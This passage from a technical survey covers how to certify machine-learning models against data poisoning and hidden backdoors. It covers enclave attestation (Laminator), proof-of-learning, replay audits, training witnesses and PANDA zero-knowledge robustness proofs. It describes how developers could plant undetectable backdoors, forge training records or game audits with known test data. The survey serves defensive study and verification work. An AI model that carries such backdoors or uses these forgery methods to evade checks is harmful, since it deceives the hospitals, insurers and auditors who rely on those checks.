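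*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) applies this idea to a language model that selects software tools. They split 50,000 examples into 500 parts and adapted a copy of a small model to each. For the median request, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the vote choose a different valid tool call. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, so stability again does not guarantee correctness. Running all 500 models one after another raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds.

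For free text, Ghitu and Wicker distinguish stability (no word changes) from validity (the attacker cannot induce a particular harmful text). Validity is easier to certify. In a test with 20 copies of another small model and one altered example, they certified an average of 6.1 tokens (words or word fragments) as stable. They also certified that an attacker could not force the model through the first 20.8 tokens of a harmful answer, on average. With nine altered examples, these averages fell to 0.5 and 9.2. The guarantees cover only the data used to adapt the model, not its original training data or attacks through prompts.

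Voting treats each model as a black box and assumes that one altered example can change its vote to anything. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) described certificates that analyse a neural network's own training process as an unsolved problem. Researchers now have exact answers for special cases. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) wrote the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as a single optimisation problem whose solution is the worst possible poisoning. They solved it for linear models with at most 320 training examples. With 100 examples, the solver could prove the worst case within an hour only when fewer than six labels were altered. The result also holds only for one random starting point and one order of the data.

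*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gives an exact and much faster way to certify robustness to altered labels, but it applies to infinitely wide networks, whose training is mathematically simpler. It also shows that analysing the internal workings of the voting models strengthens the guarantee when the training data is split into few parts, so developers may not need hundreds of models.

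Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, certify the accuracy of a whole model instead of single answers. They use a barrier certificate from control theory, which is a function of the weights that separates acceptable models from unacceptable ones. If no training step can cross the barrier, the final model is acceptable. For a digit classifier, they learned the barrier from 4,000 poisoned training runs and checked it on 1,800 more. They certified that accuracy stays at or above 90% even if an attacker changes every training image by up to 0.13 in the ℓ∞ norm.

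That guarantee has 99.99% confidence, but it allows violations in 0.5% of cases drawn from the same simulated poisonings. A real attacker would look for those cases rather than draw at random, so the method is closer to a thorough test than to a worst-case proof. *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri and Zamani, 2026) extends the method to training with random steps and guarantees a minimum probability that accuracy stays above the threshold.

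An attacker can also combine poisoning with a later change to the input, as when a chosen signal triggers a hidden flaw. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026) covers both with one certificate. Noise during training limits the influence of each example, and noise on the input limits the effect of a small ℓ2 change. The group calculated the combined effect and tested the method on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

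Smoothing over the training data has the same limitation as smoothing over images. AIhub's *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020) states that the output is guaranteed not to change, but is not guaranteed to be correct. Poisoning certificates also depend on how the developer trained the model. A hospital that receives only the finished weights cannot tell whether the developer kept the 500 parts separate or added the required noise, so it would also need a training attestation.

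## Proving how a model was trained: Laminator and proofs of training

A training attestation may help against ordinary adversarial examples as well as poisoning, because a dishonest developer can hide a weakness that no practical inspection of the finished model would reveal.

### Undetectable flaws

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It could sell this service to applicants.

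The group proved that if the bank can only submit applications and read the answers, the company can plant an undetectable flaw in a classifier produced by any training procedure. No program that runs in polynomial time can tell the flawed classifier from an honestly trained one or find an application on which they give different answers. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, as most cryptography does. The group also proved that the flaw can remain undetectable when the bank has the weights and the training data, but only for certain networks with one hidden layer and under stronger assumptions.

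If a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers and someone found a way to plant undetectable flaws in them, they could create a second classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, but which no efficient program could tell from the robust one. Goldwasser's group call this "a significant theoretical roadblock to certifying adversarial robustness".

The roadblock is less complete when the inspector has the weights. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for one of the two open-weight constructions, an attacker without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides. No efficient program can tell the backdoored networks from the honest ones, so the same attack must also work on the honest networks, which were therefore not robust in the first place.

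Bogdanov's group studied deep networks whose first layer is random, stays fixed during training and shrinks the input. They proved that a developer can plant a flaw in such a network so that even an inspector with unlimited computing power could hardly tell it from an honest one. In the usual adversarial flaw, a small change to the input changes the output a lot, but here a large change to the input barely changes the output. The developer makes that change by adding a pattern, the key, which works on any input. A pointwise certificate does not address this flaw, because it covers only nearby inputs.

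### Why pointwise certificates survive

The theorem does not make any pointwise certificate false. If an attacker can change the label of every X-ray by perturbing it within the radius ε, a sound verifier will certify none of them at that radius.

The theorem limits how often verifiers succeed. Suppose an efficient verifier could certify half of all inputs on honestly trained networks. Running it would then distinguish these networks from the flawed ones, on which it certifies nothing. If an inspector with the weights cannot detect the flaws, efficient verifiers must therefore fail on almost every input, even when the developer is honest. Certified training avoids this problem because it produces networks on which a verifier succeeds.

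Randomised smoothing also remains valid, since its guarantee holds for any base classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that averaging over noisy copies of the input protects even a maliciously designed classifier, up to a distance set by the amount of noise. But a developer who knows that amount in advance can plant a flaw triggered by larger changes.

Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, show how to make robustness checkable by restricting the form of the model. Their algorithm learns to separate two classes almost as accurately as the best flat boundary could. Its output must fit a fixed template, with four polynomial classifiers, a rule for choosing between them, and a smoothing step that adds noise and adjusts the answer. The developer hands over the template's parameters along with the model, and the user checks an input as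 follows:

1. The user rebuilds the model from the parameters and rejects it if the result differs from the model supplied.
2. The user finds the polynomial that applies to this input and estimates how often noise changes its label. If this happens in more than about 10% of cases, the user rejects the input.
3. The user also rejects the input if it lies within the radius of a point where the model switches from one polynomial to another.

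Every input that passes the check is robust, even if the developer lied about the training. If the developer ran the algorithm honestly, most inputs pass. The deterministic check assumes that P = BPP, which roughly means that randomness never makes an algorithm dramatically faster. Without that assumption, the user can build the model from the parameters using their own random numbers, but the check then has a small chance of error.

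The user still has to test the model's accuracy separately. The method is far too slow for images because its running time grows roughly as d^(1/τ²), where d is the number of input values and τ is the extra error the user will tolerate. For τ = 0.1, the exponent is around 100. The result matters as a proof of principle, and Lipschitz-bounded networks apply the same principle at a practical scale.

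### Randomness as part of the proof

Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an inspector who cannot trust the finished model needs more than proof that the developer ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. In their open-weight constructions, the dishonest developer follows the program exactly and tampers only with the random numbers that set some of the weights. The construction by Bogdanov and colleagues also changes only how the developer generates the random first layer.

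A proof of training therefore has to cover the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to do this: the verifier can supply the numbers, the developer can prove that they came from a fair source, or several servers can generate them jointly, which is safe as long as one server is honest. They also note that verified training suits a customer who specifies the program and buys only computing power. If the developer also designs the training method, someone still has to judge whether that method is good. A standard could meet this need by prescribing the program.

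### Laminator

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that the computer's owner cannot read or alter. Its contents are called an enclave. The processor can sign a statement that identifies the program in the enclave and the program's result. An outsider can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key.

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, use enclaves to make claims about machine-learning models checkable. The system relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters a single bit of a file. A training attestation comes about in five steps:

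1. The enclave starts with a Python training program. The processor hashes the program and its libraries, and this hash becomes part of the enclave's identity.
2. The program reads the training data, a description of the network and a configuration file with settings such as the loss and the number of epochs (passes through the data). It hashes each file as it reads it.
3. It trains the network inside the enclave.
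4. It hashes the finished weights, and the processor signs a statement that binds the weights to the data, the network design and the configuration.
5. The verifier checks the signature and looks up the program's hash in a list of approved programs.

For the hospital, the approved program would be an adversarial training program, and the configuration file would set the radius to 1/255. The developer could keep the X-rays and weights secret and publish only their hashes.

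Another attestation covers robustness. A program in the enclave attacks the test images with a stated ε, hashes the attacked images, and measures the network's accuracy on them. The processor signs this accuracy together with the hashes of the network and the attacked images. The signed figure is robust accuracy under one attack, not certified accuracy.

The description of this attestation does not name the attack. It also does not list the model as an input to the program that creates the attacked images, although the signed statement includes the model's hash. A standard would have to specify both the attack and the model it targets. Images designed to fool a different network usually do less damage, so a developer who used them would overstate the model's robustness.

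The signed statements all identify the model by the same hash, so the verifier can combine them into a model card, a short document describing its training and performance. An outside body can add a certificate for a dataset, for example to confirm that the test X-rays are suitable. Laminator can also attest individual answers, so the hospital could confirm that a diagnosis came from the model on the card and not a cheaper substitute.

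### Cost and hardware

Duddu and colleagues tested Laminator on an Intel server processor with SGX, Intel's technology for enclaves. They trained six models on census records, photographs of faces and film reviews. The smallest had 12,290 parameters and the largest, a reduced version of VGG16, had 14.7 million. Hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to the training time. For VGG16, they added 1.4 seconds to a run of almost 11 hours.

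Attesting a model's accuracy added at most 0.35% to the running time. Attesting a single answer added between 40% and 3,955%, because the processor takes about 30 milliseconds to produce a signature, which is often longer than the model takes to answer. The measured times imply that this would fall to between 17% and 117% if the processor instead attested a key once and the enclave used that key to sign every answer.

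The group timed four kinds of attestation, but not the one for robustness. Signing it should take no longer than signing the others, but running the attack would take much longer. VGG16 trained at about three face images per second. At that speed, attacking the 11,853 test images with 20 gradient steps each would take about 21 hours.

These percentages also exclude the largest slowdown, which comes from training on a CPU instead of the GPUs most developers use. The face images measured only 48 by 48 pixels. If training time grows in proportion to the number of pixels, ten passes through 100,000 X-rays of 224 by 224 pixels would take about 82 days on the same machine. Adversarial training with 20 attack steps would take more than four years.

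Nvidia's H100 GPU can work with a processor's enclave, and the group planned to support it. A complete attestation of a large training run would have to cover each of its many GPUs and the connections between them. None of the training proofs compared below does this in hardware. The largest, published in September 2026, used two H100s but relied on protected software.

Enclaves also require trust in the manufacturer. An attacker who extracts a processor's signing key, as researchers have done with SGX, can sign any statement. Duddu and colleagues leave this problem to the manufacturers.

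### What a certificate of adversarial training must record

A hash of the configuration file proves that the file has not changed, but a hospital also needs to know what the file contains. The table lists, with examples, the entries that a certificate for the X-ray network would need.

| Entry | Example | Risk if the certificate omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Projected gradient descent on the training loss, with a random start | The developer may have used a much weaker attack |
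| Steps | 20 steps of 0.25/255 each | The network may resist only a one-step attack |
| Radius | ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, with brightness from 0 to 1 | The radius has no clear meaning |
| Data | Hashes of 100,000 labelled X-rays and of their order in training | The developer may have added, removed or altered images |
| Seed | A number that the assessor drew after the developer had submitted everything else | The initial weights may contain a hidden flaw |
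| Stopping rule | Keep the weights with the highest accuracy under attack on 5,000 separate X-rays | The developer may have trained for too long |
| Other settings | Network design, optimiser, learning rates and batch size | Nobody can repeat the run |
| Computing environment | Number format, software versions and type of GPU | An auditor cannot tell rounding differences from cheating |

The seed is the starting value from which a program generates all its random numbers. A developer who chose the seed could also train with many seeds and submit only the best-looking result, so the assessor should allow one seed per application.

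### Faithful training and fragile models

Even if every entry is correct, adversarial training can produce a fragile network. Two kinds of overfitting cause this.

Catastrophic overfitting mainly affects training with a one-step attack, which developers use because it needs one extra pass through the network per update instead of 20. The attack always changes the image by the full permitted amount, so the network can learn to classify those images correctly but still misclassify images that are changed less.

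Suppose the correct label's margin over its rival is 0.4 for the original X-ray, −0.2 at half the permitted distance, and 0.3 at the full distance. The one-step attack tests only the full distance, so it misses the error at half the distance, which an attack with smaller steps finds. When this happens across the dataset, accuracy under the smaller-step attack can fall to almost zero within a short stretch of training, while accuracy under the one-step attack used in training remains high.

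Robust overfitting also occurs with strong attacks. As training continues, the network gets better at resisting attacks on the training images but worse at resisting attacks on new ones. Accuracy on unaltered test images may keep improving, so a developer who watches only that figure will miss the problem. The usual remedy is to measure accuracy under attack on separate images after every epoch and keep the version that scores highest. The certificate therefore needs a stopping rule, and the separate images need a hash too.

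In either case, an enclave would sign a true statement about how the developer trained a fragile network. A standard that accepted training attestations would therefore also have to require testing the finished weights with a stronger attack than the one used in training. Duddu and colleagues say that Laminator can attest any property that a Python program can compute, so the program could also run a verifier. The processor would then sign the network's certified accuracy.

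The hospital would learn more about robustness from that result than from the training record. The record is still useful for questions that can't be answered from the weights, such as whether the developer trained on the test images or kept the parts of the data separate for a poisoning certificate.

### Proof-of-learning

Other methods need no special hardware because someone repeats part of the training to check it. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that the developer save the network's weights at regular intervals and record which training examples were used between saves. A verifier loads one set of saved weights, repeats the training up to the next save and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

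The results never match exactly because GPUs round differently from run to run. When Jia and colleagues retrained a small CIFAR-10 network from start to finish with the same initial weights and image order, the new weights were almost as far from the original weights as those of an independently trained network. After a single step, the difference was about a thousandth of that distance. The verifier therefore has to check short stretches of training and accept small differences. Saving the weights about once per epoch was often enough, and many developers do this anyway.

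The group argued that forging such a record would take at least as much computing as real training, but others soon published a counterexample. A forger who has the finished weights and the training data, but no record of the training, can invent a series of earlier weights that lie very close together. The forger then alters the data so that repeating the training hardly moves the weights, and every difference falls within the verifier's tolerance. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) shows that a verifier could stop this forgery by checking shorter stretches of training, but it also presents attacks that work in every configuration and need only a fraction of the computing that the earlier forgery did.

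Their attacks exploit the tolerance for rounding differences and the rule that the verifier checks only the largest changes in the weights. That rule lets the forger steer the verifier towards parts of the record that won't expose the forgery. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better theory of how neural networks learn. A developer could in principle train a network without adversarial examples, which takes less compute, and then forge a record of adversarial training that ends in the same weights.

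### Auditing by replay

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) also repeat part of the training, but they compare gradients, the adjustments computed at each step, instead of weights. They first repeat honest training on different GPUs to measure how much the gradients normally vary. During an audit, any difference larger than this counts as cheating. Before the audit, the developer must publish hashes of all the saved weights on a blockchain, a public record that nobody can quietly edit. A random draw then selects which stretches of training a committee will repeat.

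The group tested the method on several models, including the language model Qwen3-4B, in which they trained 24.9 million parameters. They estimated that auditing 5% of a run with a five-member committee would add 14.3% to the total computation. The method detected every kind of cheating they tried, such as skipping a tenth of each batch or calculating with less precision than promised. When the saved weights were 2,000 steps apart, it always detected an attack on Qwen3-4B that the older comparison of weights missed every time.

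The verdict is reliable only if most of the committee is honest, and the committee sees the training data whenever it repeats a stretch of training. If a developer cheats in only one stretch, an audit of 5% of the stretches has a 5% chance of selecting it. The method therefore requires a deposit, which the developer forfeits if caught.

A developer who skimps on adversarial training to save money would be easier to catch than one who plants a hidden flaw. With 20 attack steps per update, skipping the attack saves about 95% of the computing, but only if the developer skips it in most updates, so almost any stretch of training that the committee repeats would expose the fraud. Planting a hidden flaw could take far fewer altered steps, or only a manipulated seed.

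Su and colleagues did not test adversarial training, which may be harder to replay than ordinary training. When a pixel's gradient is close to zero, a rounding difference can flip the gradient's sign, and the attack then changes the pixel's value in the opposite direction. Honest runs may therefore differ more from one another, and an auditor would have to measure this variation before relying on a replay.

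### Zero-knowledge proofs and training witnesses

A zero-knowledge proof of training would remove the need to trust a manufacturer or a committee. The developer publishes a cryptographic proof that every training update followed the rules, without revealing the data or the weights. The obstacle is that these proofs are slow to produce. Duddu and colleagues cite a system that took 72 seconds per epoch for logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network, on about 260,000 records.

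*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites a faster system, zkDL, that takes just under a second to prove each update for a network with 10 million parameters. The CIFAR-10 runs in the proof-of-learning experiments had 78,000 updates, so proving one run at that rate would take up to 22 hours. If the proof also had to cover 20 attack steps per update, and each took as long to prove as an update, it would take about 19 days. Researchers have also sketched designs for much larger models, but these designs would need dedicated hardware.

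Liu and Sharma propose a compromise, which they call a training witness. As the developer trains the model, a second program on the same computer records fingerprints of each batch of data and of the weights before and after each update. It signs the records and links them in a chain, so nobody can later remove or replace one. It also picks about 1% of the updates at random, repeats them immediately and records whether the results agree. The verifier only has to check the chain, which takes much less computation than repeating the training.

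Fingerprinting all the weights after every update would be slow, so the program records only their projection onto a small number of fixed directions. The two researchers proved that a change to the weights that preserves this projection must affect many weights at once, so spot checks of individual weights are likely to reveal it.

They trained language models with up to 2.02 billion parameters on two H100 GPUs. The witness increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. In tests, it detected with near certainty the amounts of altered training data that earlier studies had found sufficient to poison a model. Smaller manipulations are harder to catch. If repeating 1% of the updates were the only safeguard, a developer who falsified 100 updates would escape detection 37% of the time, and detection would become 99% likely only at about 460 false updates.

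The table compares the methods. The costs are not measured in the same way, so they give only a rough idea of the differences.

| Method | What the verifier has to trust | Reported cost | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laminator | The processor's manufacturer | At most 0.32% more time than the same training in an enclave | 14.7 million parameters |
| Proof-of-learning | That nobody forged the record, which is possible | Saved weights, plus repeated training by the verifier | ResNet-50, an image classifier |
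| OVIG | An honest majority in the audit committee | 14.3% more computing for a 5% audit | Qwen3-4B, with 24.9 million parameters trained |
| zkDL | Cryptographic assumptions | Just under one second per update | 10 million parameters |
| Training witnesses | A disguised program on the developer's computer | At most 19% more time and 11% more memory | 2.02 billion parameters |

Training witnesses come closest to what a certificate of adversarial training needs. The method works for any update that depends only on recorded inputs, so the update could include the attack, and repeating the update would also check the attack. The verifier has the initial weights from the start, and an assessor could generate them to rule out a manipulated seed. A further check can confirm that the test X-rays were not in the training data.

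The weak point is the program that signs the records, because it runs on a computer that the developer controls. Liu and Sharma protect it only by obfuscation, which scrambles its code to make it hard to understand or modify, and they assume that the developer cannot break this protection. Their security proof instead assumes a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves that a program ran correctly but would be slower. For a network the size of the hospital's, an assessor could run the signing program in an enclave on the processor while the GPUs do the training, but nobody in these studies has tested that combination.

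## Proving robustness without revealing the model: PANDA

An assessor needs the weights of the hospital's network to run a verifier such as CROWN on it, but the developer has good reasons to keep them secret. They are valuable intellectual property, attackers can use them to design adversarial examples, and they can leak information about the patients whose X-rays the developer used for training. If the developer showed the weights to the assessor in confidence, the hospital would have to take the assessor's word for the result. If an enclave ran the verifier and signed the result, the hospital would have to trust the processor's manufacturer. Zhong and colleagues designed PANDA to prove CROWN's result cryptographically, so that anyone can check it without seeing the weights.

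### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

To commit to a model, the developer combines its weights with a secret random number, applies a public function such as a hash, and publishes the short result, called a commitment. The commitment is hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the weights, and binding, meaning the developer cannot later find different weights that fit it. If the random number were left out, anyone who guessed the weights could confirm the guess by computing the same hash.

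A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an assessor that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement is public, for example "the network behind this commitment gives the same label to every image within this radius of this image". The evidence, here the weights and CROWN's calculations, stays private. The proof system must be complete, meaning that an honest developer can always convince the assessor of a true statement. It must also be sound, meaning that a dishonest developer with realistic computing power can almost never convince the assessor of a false one.

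The basic technique is to test an equation at one random point. Suppose the developer has three secret polynomials f, g and h, and claims that f times g equals h:

1. The developer commits to all three polynomials.
2. The assessor picks a random number r.
3. The developer reveals f(r), g(r) and h(r), with a short proof that these values match the commitments.
4. The assessor checks that f(r) times g(r) equals h(r).

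If the claim is false, f · g − h is a nonzero polynomial, so it equals zero at most at d points, where d is its degree. PANDA works with about 10⁷⁶ possible values of r, so even if d is one million, a false claim passes with probability below 10⁻⁷⁰. The three revealed values leak a little information about the polynomials, so a full zero-knowledge version masks them with random numbers.

The developer must commit to the polynomials before learning r. Otherwise, the developer could choose polynomials that satisfy the equation at r and almost nowhere else.

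PANDA represents each table of weights as a polynomial that passes through its entries, so tests of this kind can check the multiplications in a network. For other operations, the developer proves that a secret number appears in a public table. For example, the developer can use a table of the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 to prove that a number lies in that range, and a table of pairs (z, ReLU(z)) to prove that they applied a ReLU correctly.

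### How PANDA proves a bound

Most earlier zero-knowledge systems for machine learning proved that a model had computed an answer or completed its training correctly. Some went further. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes ZKAUDIT, which can check properties of the training data, such as copyright, without revealing the data. PANDA proves robustness as follows:

1. The developer and the assessor agree on an image, an ℓ∞ radius, the number and size of the network's layers, and a claim, such as "no rival label outscores the predicted label anywhere within the radius".
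2. The developer runs CROWN privately and records every bound and intermediate result.
3. The developer commits to the weights and to this record.
4. The developer proves that each step in the record follows from the previous ones and that the final bounds support the claim.
5. The assessor checks the proof against the commitments.

CROWN encloses each activation (a ReLU or a similar function) between two straight lines. Finding good lines can take a long search, but the developer does this outside the proof. The assessor needs evidence only that the lines enclose the function. The proof-producing version of Marabou divides the work in the same way.

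For a ReLU whose input ranges from l to u, the developer proves that the upper line matches the ReLU at both ends of the range. The ReLU's graph only bends upwards, so the line cannot dip below it in between. The lower line must pass through the origin with a slope a of 0 or 1, which the developer proves with the equation a(a − 1) = 0. In the earlier two-ReLU network at ε = 0.14, the first ReLU's input ranges from −0.08 to 0.48, and CROWN's upper line is (6/7)(z + 0.08). This line gives 0 at one end and 0.48 at the other, as the ReLU does.

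S-shaped activations such as the sigmoid and tanh need more checks because they bend both ways. The gap between such a curve σ and a line h can be smallest only at the ends of the range or where the curve is exactly as steep as the line. This happens at one point z₁ in the left half of the curve and one point z₂ in the right half. Four inequalities are enough to prove that h is a valid upper line:

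$$\sigma(l) \le h(l), \quad \sigma(u) \le h(u), \quad \sigma(z_1) \le h(z_1), \quad 0 \le (u - z_2)\,\big(h(z_2) - \sigma(z_2)\big)$$

The product in the last inequality lets the developer avoid revealing whether z₂ is within the range, which depends on the secret weights. The line has to lie above the curve at z₂ only if z₂ is within the range. If z₂ is less than u, the first factor is positive, and the inequality requires the line to be above the curve. If z₂ is greater than u, the first factor is negative, and the inequality holds if the line is at or below the curve at z₂. CROWN's lines always meet this second condition, so the same check works in both cases.

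CROWN also uses either the upper or the lower line, depending on the sign of a number calculated from the weights. To hide the sign, the developer splits each such number into a positive and a negative part, one of which is zero, and the proof applies the upper line to one part and the lower line to the other.

### Speed and scale

Zhong and colleagues tested PANDA on networks that read handwritten digits, sort medical queries into high and low risk, or choose safe actions for a lunar robot. Each job ran on one processor core with up to 72 GiB of memory. The table gives average results per input. All the networks use ReLUs except the one marked tanh.

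| Network | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one hidden layer of 20 neurons | 23 s | 1.0 s | 3 MB |
| Digits, two hidden layers of 1,024 | 102 s | 4.6 s | 9 MB |
| Digits, three hidden layers of 1,024 | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
| Digits, three hidden layers of 1,024, tanh | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB |
| Medical queries, one hidden layer of 128 | 23 s | 0.8 s | 3 MB |
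| Lunar robot, two hidden layers of 64 | 37 s | 1.5 s | 5 MB |

The largest networks have 2.9 million parameters, and the group reports that they take about 5 minutes to prove and 10 seconds to verify. An assessor who had the weights of the largest ReLU network could run CROWN in 0.44 seconds. Keeping the weights secret therefore multiplies the assessor's computing time by about 20 and the developer's by about 500.

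The closest earlier system, FairProof, handles networks with only about 100 parameters. It was designed to prove that characteristics such as race or gender do not affect a model's decision about a person. It lists every combination of active and inactive ReLUs, which grows exponentially in number with the size of the network. On a tiny network that both systems could handle, PANDA took 35 seconds to produce a proof and FairProof took 66, although FairProof's proof was about 200 times smaller. On the smallest digit network, FairProof failed on all five test images, exceeding an hour on four and running out of its 512 GiB of memory on the fifth.

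PANDA proved every claim that CROWN could certify, and CROWN certified at least 93 of the 100 digit images for every network. However, networks with only ordinary or adversarial training, like these, are usually hard to certify, so the radii were probably very small.

### The cost of a test set

Each proof covers one image at one radius. For a test set of 10,000 images, generating the proofs for the largest ReLU network would take about 628 hours, or 26 days, on one core. The proofs would take up 170 GB, and the assessor would need another 27 hours to check them. CROWN, which needs the weights, would certify the same images in about 73 minutes.

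The proofs are independent, so 100 cores could finish in just over six hours, but might need 7,200 GiB of memory in total. An assessor could instead test a random sample. With 500 images, proving would take 31 hours on one core, and the certified accuracy would have a margin of error of at most 4.4 percentage points at 95% confidence, or about 6 by Hoeffding's more cautious bound.

These times come from a version of PANDA that is not yet zero-knowledge. The group left out the random masks for simplicity and estimates that adding them would increase proving time by only a small constant factor. They warn developers not to use the program to protect confidential weights until the masks are added.

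### Other limits

Cryptographic proofs work with whole numbers, so PANDA quantises the network, scaling and rounding every value to a whole number, usually of 14 bits. The final bounds differed from CROWN's by up to 6.3% on the digit networks. Zhong and colleagues have not proved that these rounding errors are harmless, so a valid proof does not strictly guarantee robustness even for the quantised network, let alone for the floating-point version that a hospital might run. They measured the errors on unmanipulated networks, but Murray's networks with huge biases suggest that a dishonest developer could make such errors much worse. Another system, Azkaban, published at about the same time, accounts for quantisation errors rigorously, but its proofs are larger and take longer to produce.

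The number and size of the layers are public, though a developer can disguise them by adding dummy layers. *Structured Matrix Constraint Systems for Architecture-Hiding Succinct Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Networks* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol that hides the design and scales to networks with up to a billion parameters. To prove robustness with it, a developer would have to add a verifier's calculations.

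The image is also public, which is a problem if it is a patient's X-ray. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that hides the image from the developer and the weights from the hospital. The two sides compute CROWN's bounds jointly, in 0.1 to 200 seconds depending on the network and the connection. The method assumes that both sides follow the protocol honestly, and a third party cannot check the result afterwards.

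PANDA's largest networks are far smaller than many in commercial use. VGG16, the image classifier in the verification competition, has almost 50 times as many parameters. For a network with m layers of n neurons, PANDA's running time grows roughly as m²n³, so doubling the width of every layer could multiply the time by eight. PANDA also inherits CROWN's loose bounds, so it works best on networks with certified training.

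A hospital also needs to know that the network it uses is the one the developer committed to. The developer could prove this for each diagnosis with another zero-knowledge proof, but *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (2025) notes that such proofs require a lot of computation and lose precision for the same reason as PANDA's.

Developers could publish proofs only for images on which their network does well. To prevent this, the assessor should choose the images and count every missing proof as a failure.

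### Audits on known test data

Choosing the images is not enough if the developer knows them in advance. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed that a provider who knows the test data can pass a cryptographic audit with a bad model. In one case, the audit correctly certified an accuracy of over 99%, but the model scored below 30% on fresh data from the same source. The provider passed without breaking the cryptography, because the proof covered only one particular set of test data.

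The group imagine an insurer that saves money by rejecting claims. It could pass an accuracy audit and then use the certified model to reject claims it should pay. This would not violate the commitment, because the insurer would not switch models after the audit. A proof that the insurer followed the agreed training program would not prevent the deception either, and standard statistical tests did not detect it.

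Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes for certifying accuracy, fairness or privacy and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three are vulnerable as described. The other three do not specify when the provider sees the test data, but their designers suggest using public datasets, which would make them vulnerable. FairProof is one of the three unaffected schemes because it checks the model's decisions continuously while the model is in use.

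The group's proofs and main experiments concern decision trees, which classify a case through a series of yes-or-no questions. The group has only preliminary results for neural networks and did not test robustness certificates. A PANDA proof for one image is just as valid if the developer knew the image beforehand. But knowing the test images beforehand can make certified accuracy misleading, because a developer might produce a network that is robust around those images and fragile elsewhere.

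### Committing before the test

The remedy is to fix the model before anyone draws the test data:

1. The provider commits to the model.
2. The auditor draws fresh examples at random from the population on which people will use the model and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model performs well enough on these examples.

This works for the same reason that the random point r works in a zero-knowledge proof. The commitment prevents the provider from adapting the model to the examples, so the model's performance on them is a fair estimate of its future performance.

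A finite sample cannot reveal the exact error rate, so the guarantee includes a tolerance δ. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most t and draws n examples. The model passes if its error rate on them is at most t + δ. A model with a true error rate of at most t will then almost always pass, and one with a true error rate above t + 2δ will almost always fail. In each case, the probability of the wrong verdict is at most

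$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}$$

With 10,000 examples and a tolerance of 0.02, this probability is below 0.1%. Halving the tolerance to 0.01 requires four times as many examples for the same confidence. Luck and colleagues proved that the protocol keeps the model secret and gives this guarantee even against a dishonest provider, as long as the commitment and the zero-knowledge proof are secure.

The same calculation applies to certified accuracy if the assessor counts an image as an error whenever the network's label is wrong or the proof is missing. Suppose a standard aims for a certified accuracy of 60%. After the developer has committed to the network, the assessor draws 10,000 new X-rays and passes the network if at least 58% have both a correct label and a valid proof. The hospital can then be confident that the true certified accuracy is at least 56%. With PANDA, this would take about 26 days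 on one core for a network like the largest ReLU one. The X-rays would also have to be collected and labelled.

Each audit reveals its test data to the provider, so the auditor needs new data for the next one, unless they hide the data with further cryptography or audit the model continuously on real users' data. A standard can therefore prescribe how an assessor draws test images but cannot publish a fixed set. This rules out public test sets such as CIFAR-10's, on which most published certified accuracies were measured.

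The protocol also does not fix certificates that depend on private training data, such as a proof that the developer trained with differential privacy. The provider supplies those data, so the auditor cannot draw a fresh sample. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, but leave the details to future work.

### A certificate of generalisation

Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, try to certify without test data that a model will do well on new data. They start from the observation that models tend to generalise better if small changes to their weights hardly affect the training loss. The developer trains the finished network for a few more steps, each on a small random batch of training data. At each step, the developer calculates how much the loss would rise if the weights moved a short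 distance in the worst direction. If this figure varies little from step to step, the network probably generalises well.

The group call this fluctuation directional sharpness. Across 1,152 image classifiers, directional sharpness had a rank correlation of 0.81 or 0.90, depending on batch size, with the gap between test and training loss, compared with about 0.6 for older measures. It also exposed some faults that ordinary testing missed. When the group hid a backdoor in a network by poisoning 1% of its training images, test accuracy stayed the same, but directional sharpness was 16 times as high as in a clean network.

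A zero-knowledge proof of directional sharpness has to cover only a few training steps. The group estimates, from another system's published figures, that the proof would take 89 minutes for the image classifier VGG-11. Proving the whole training run would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years.

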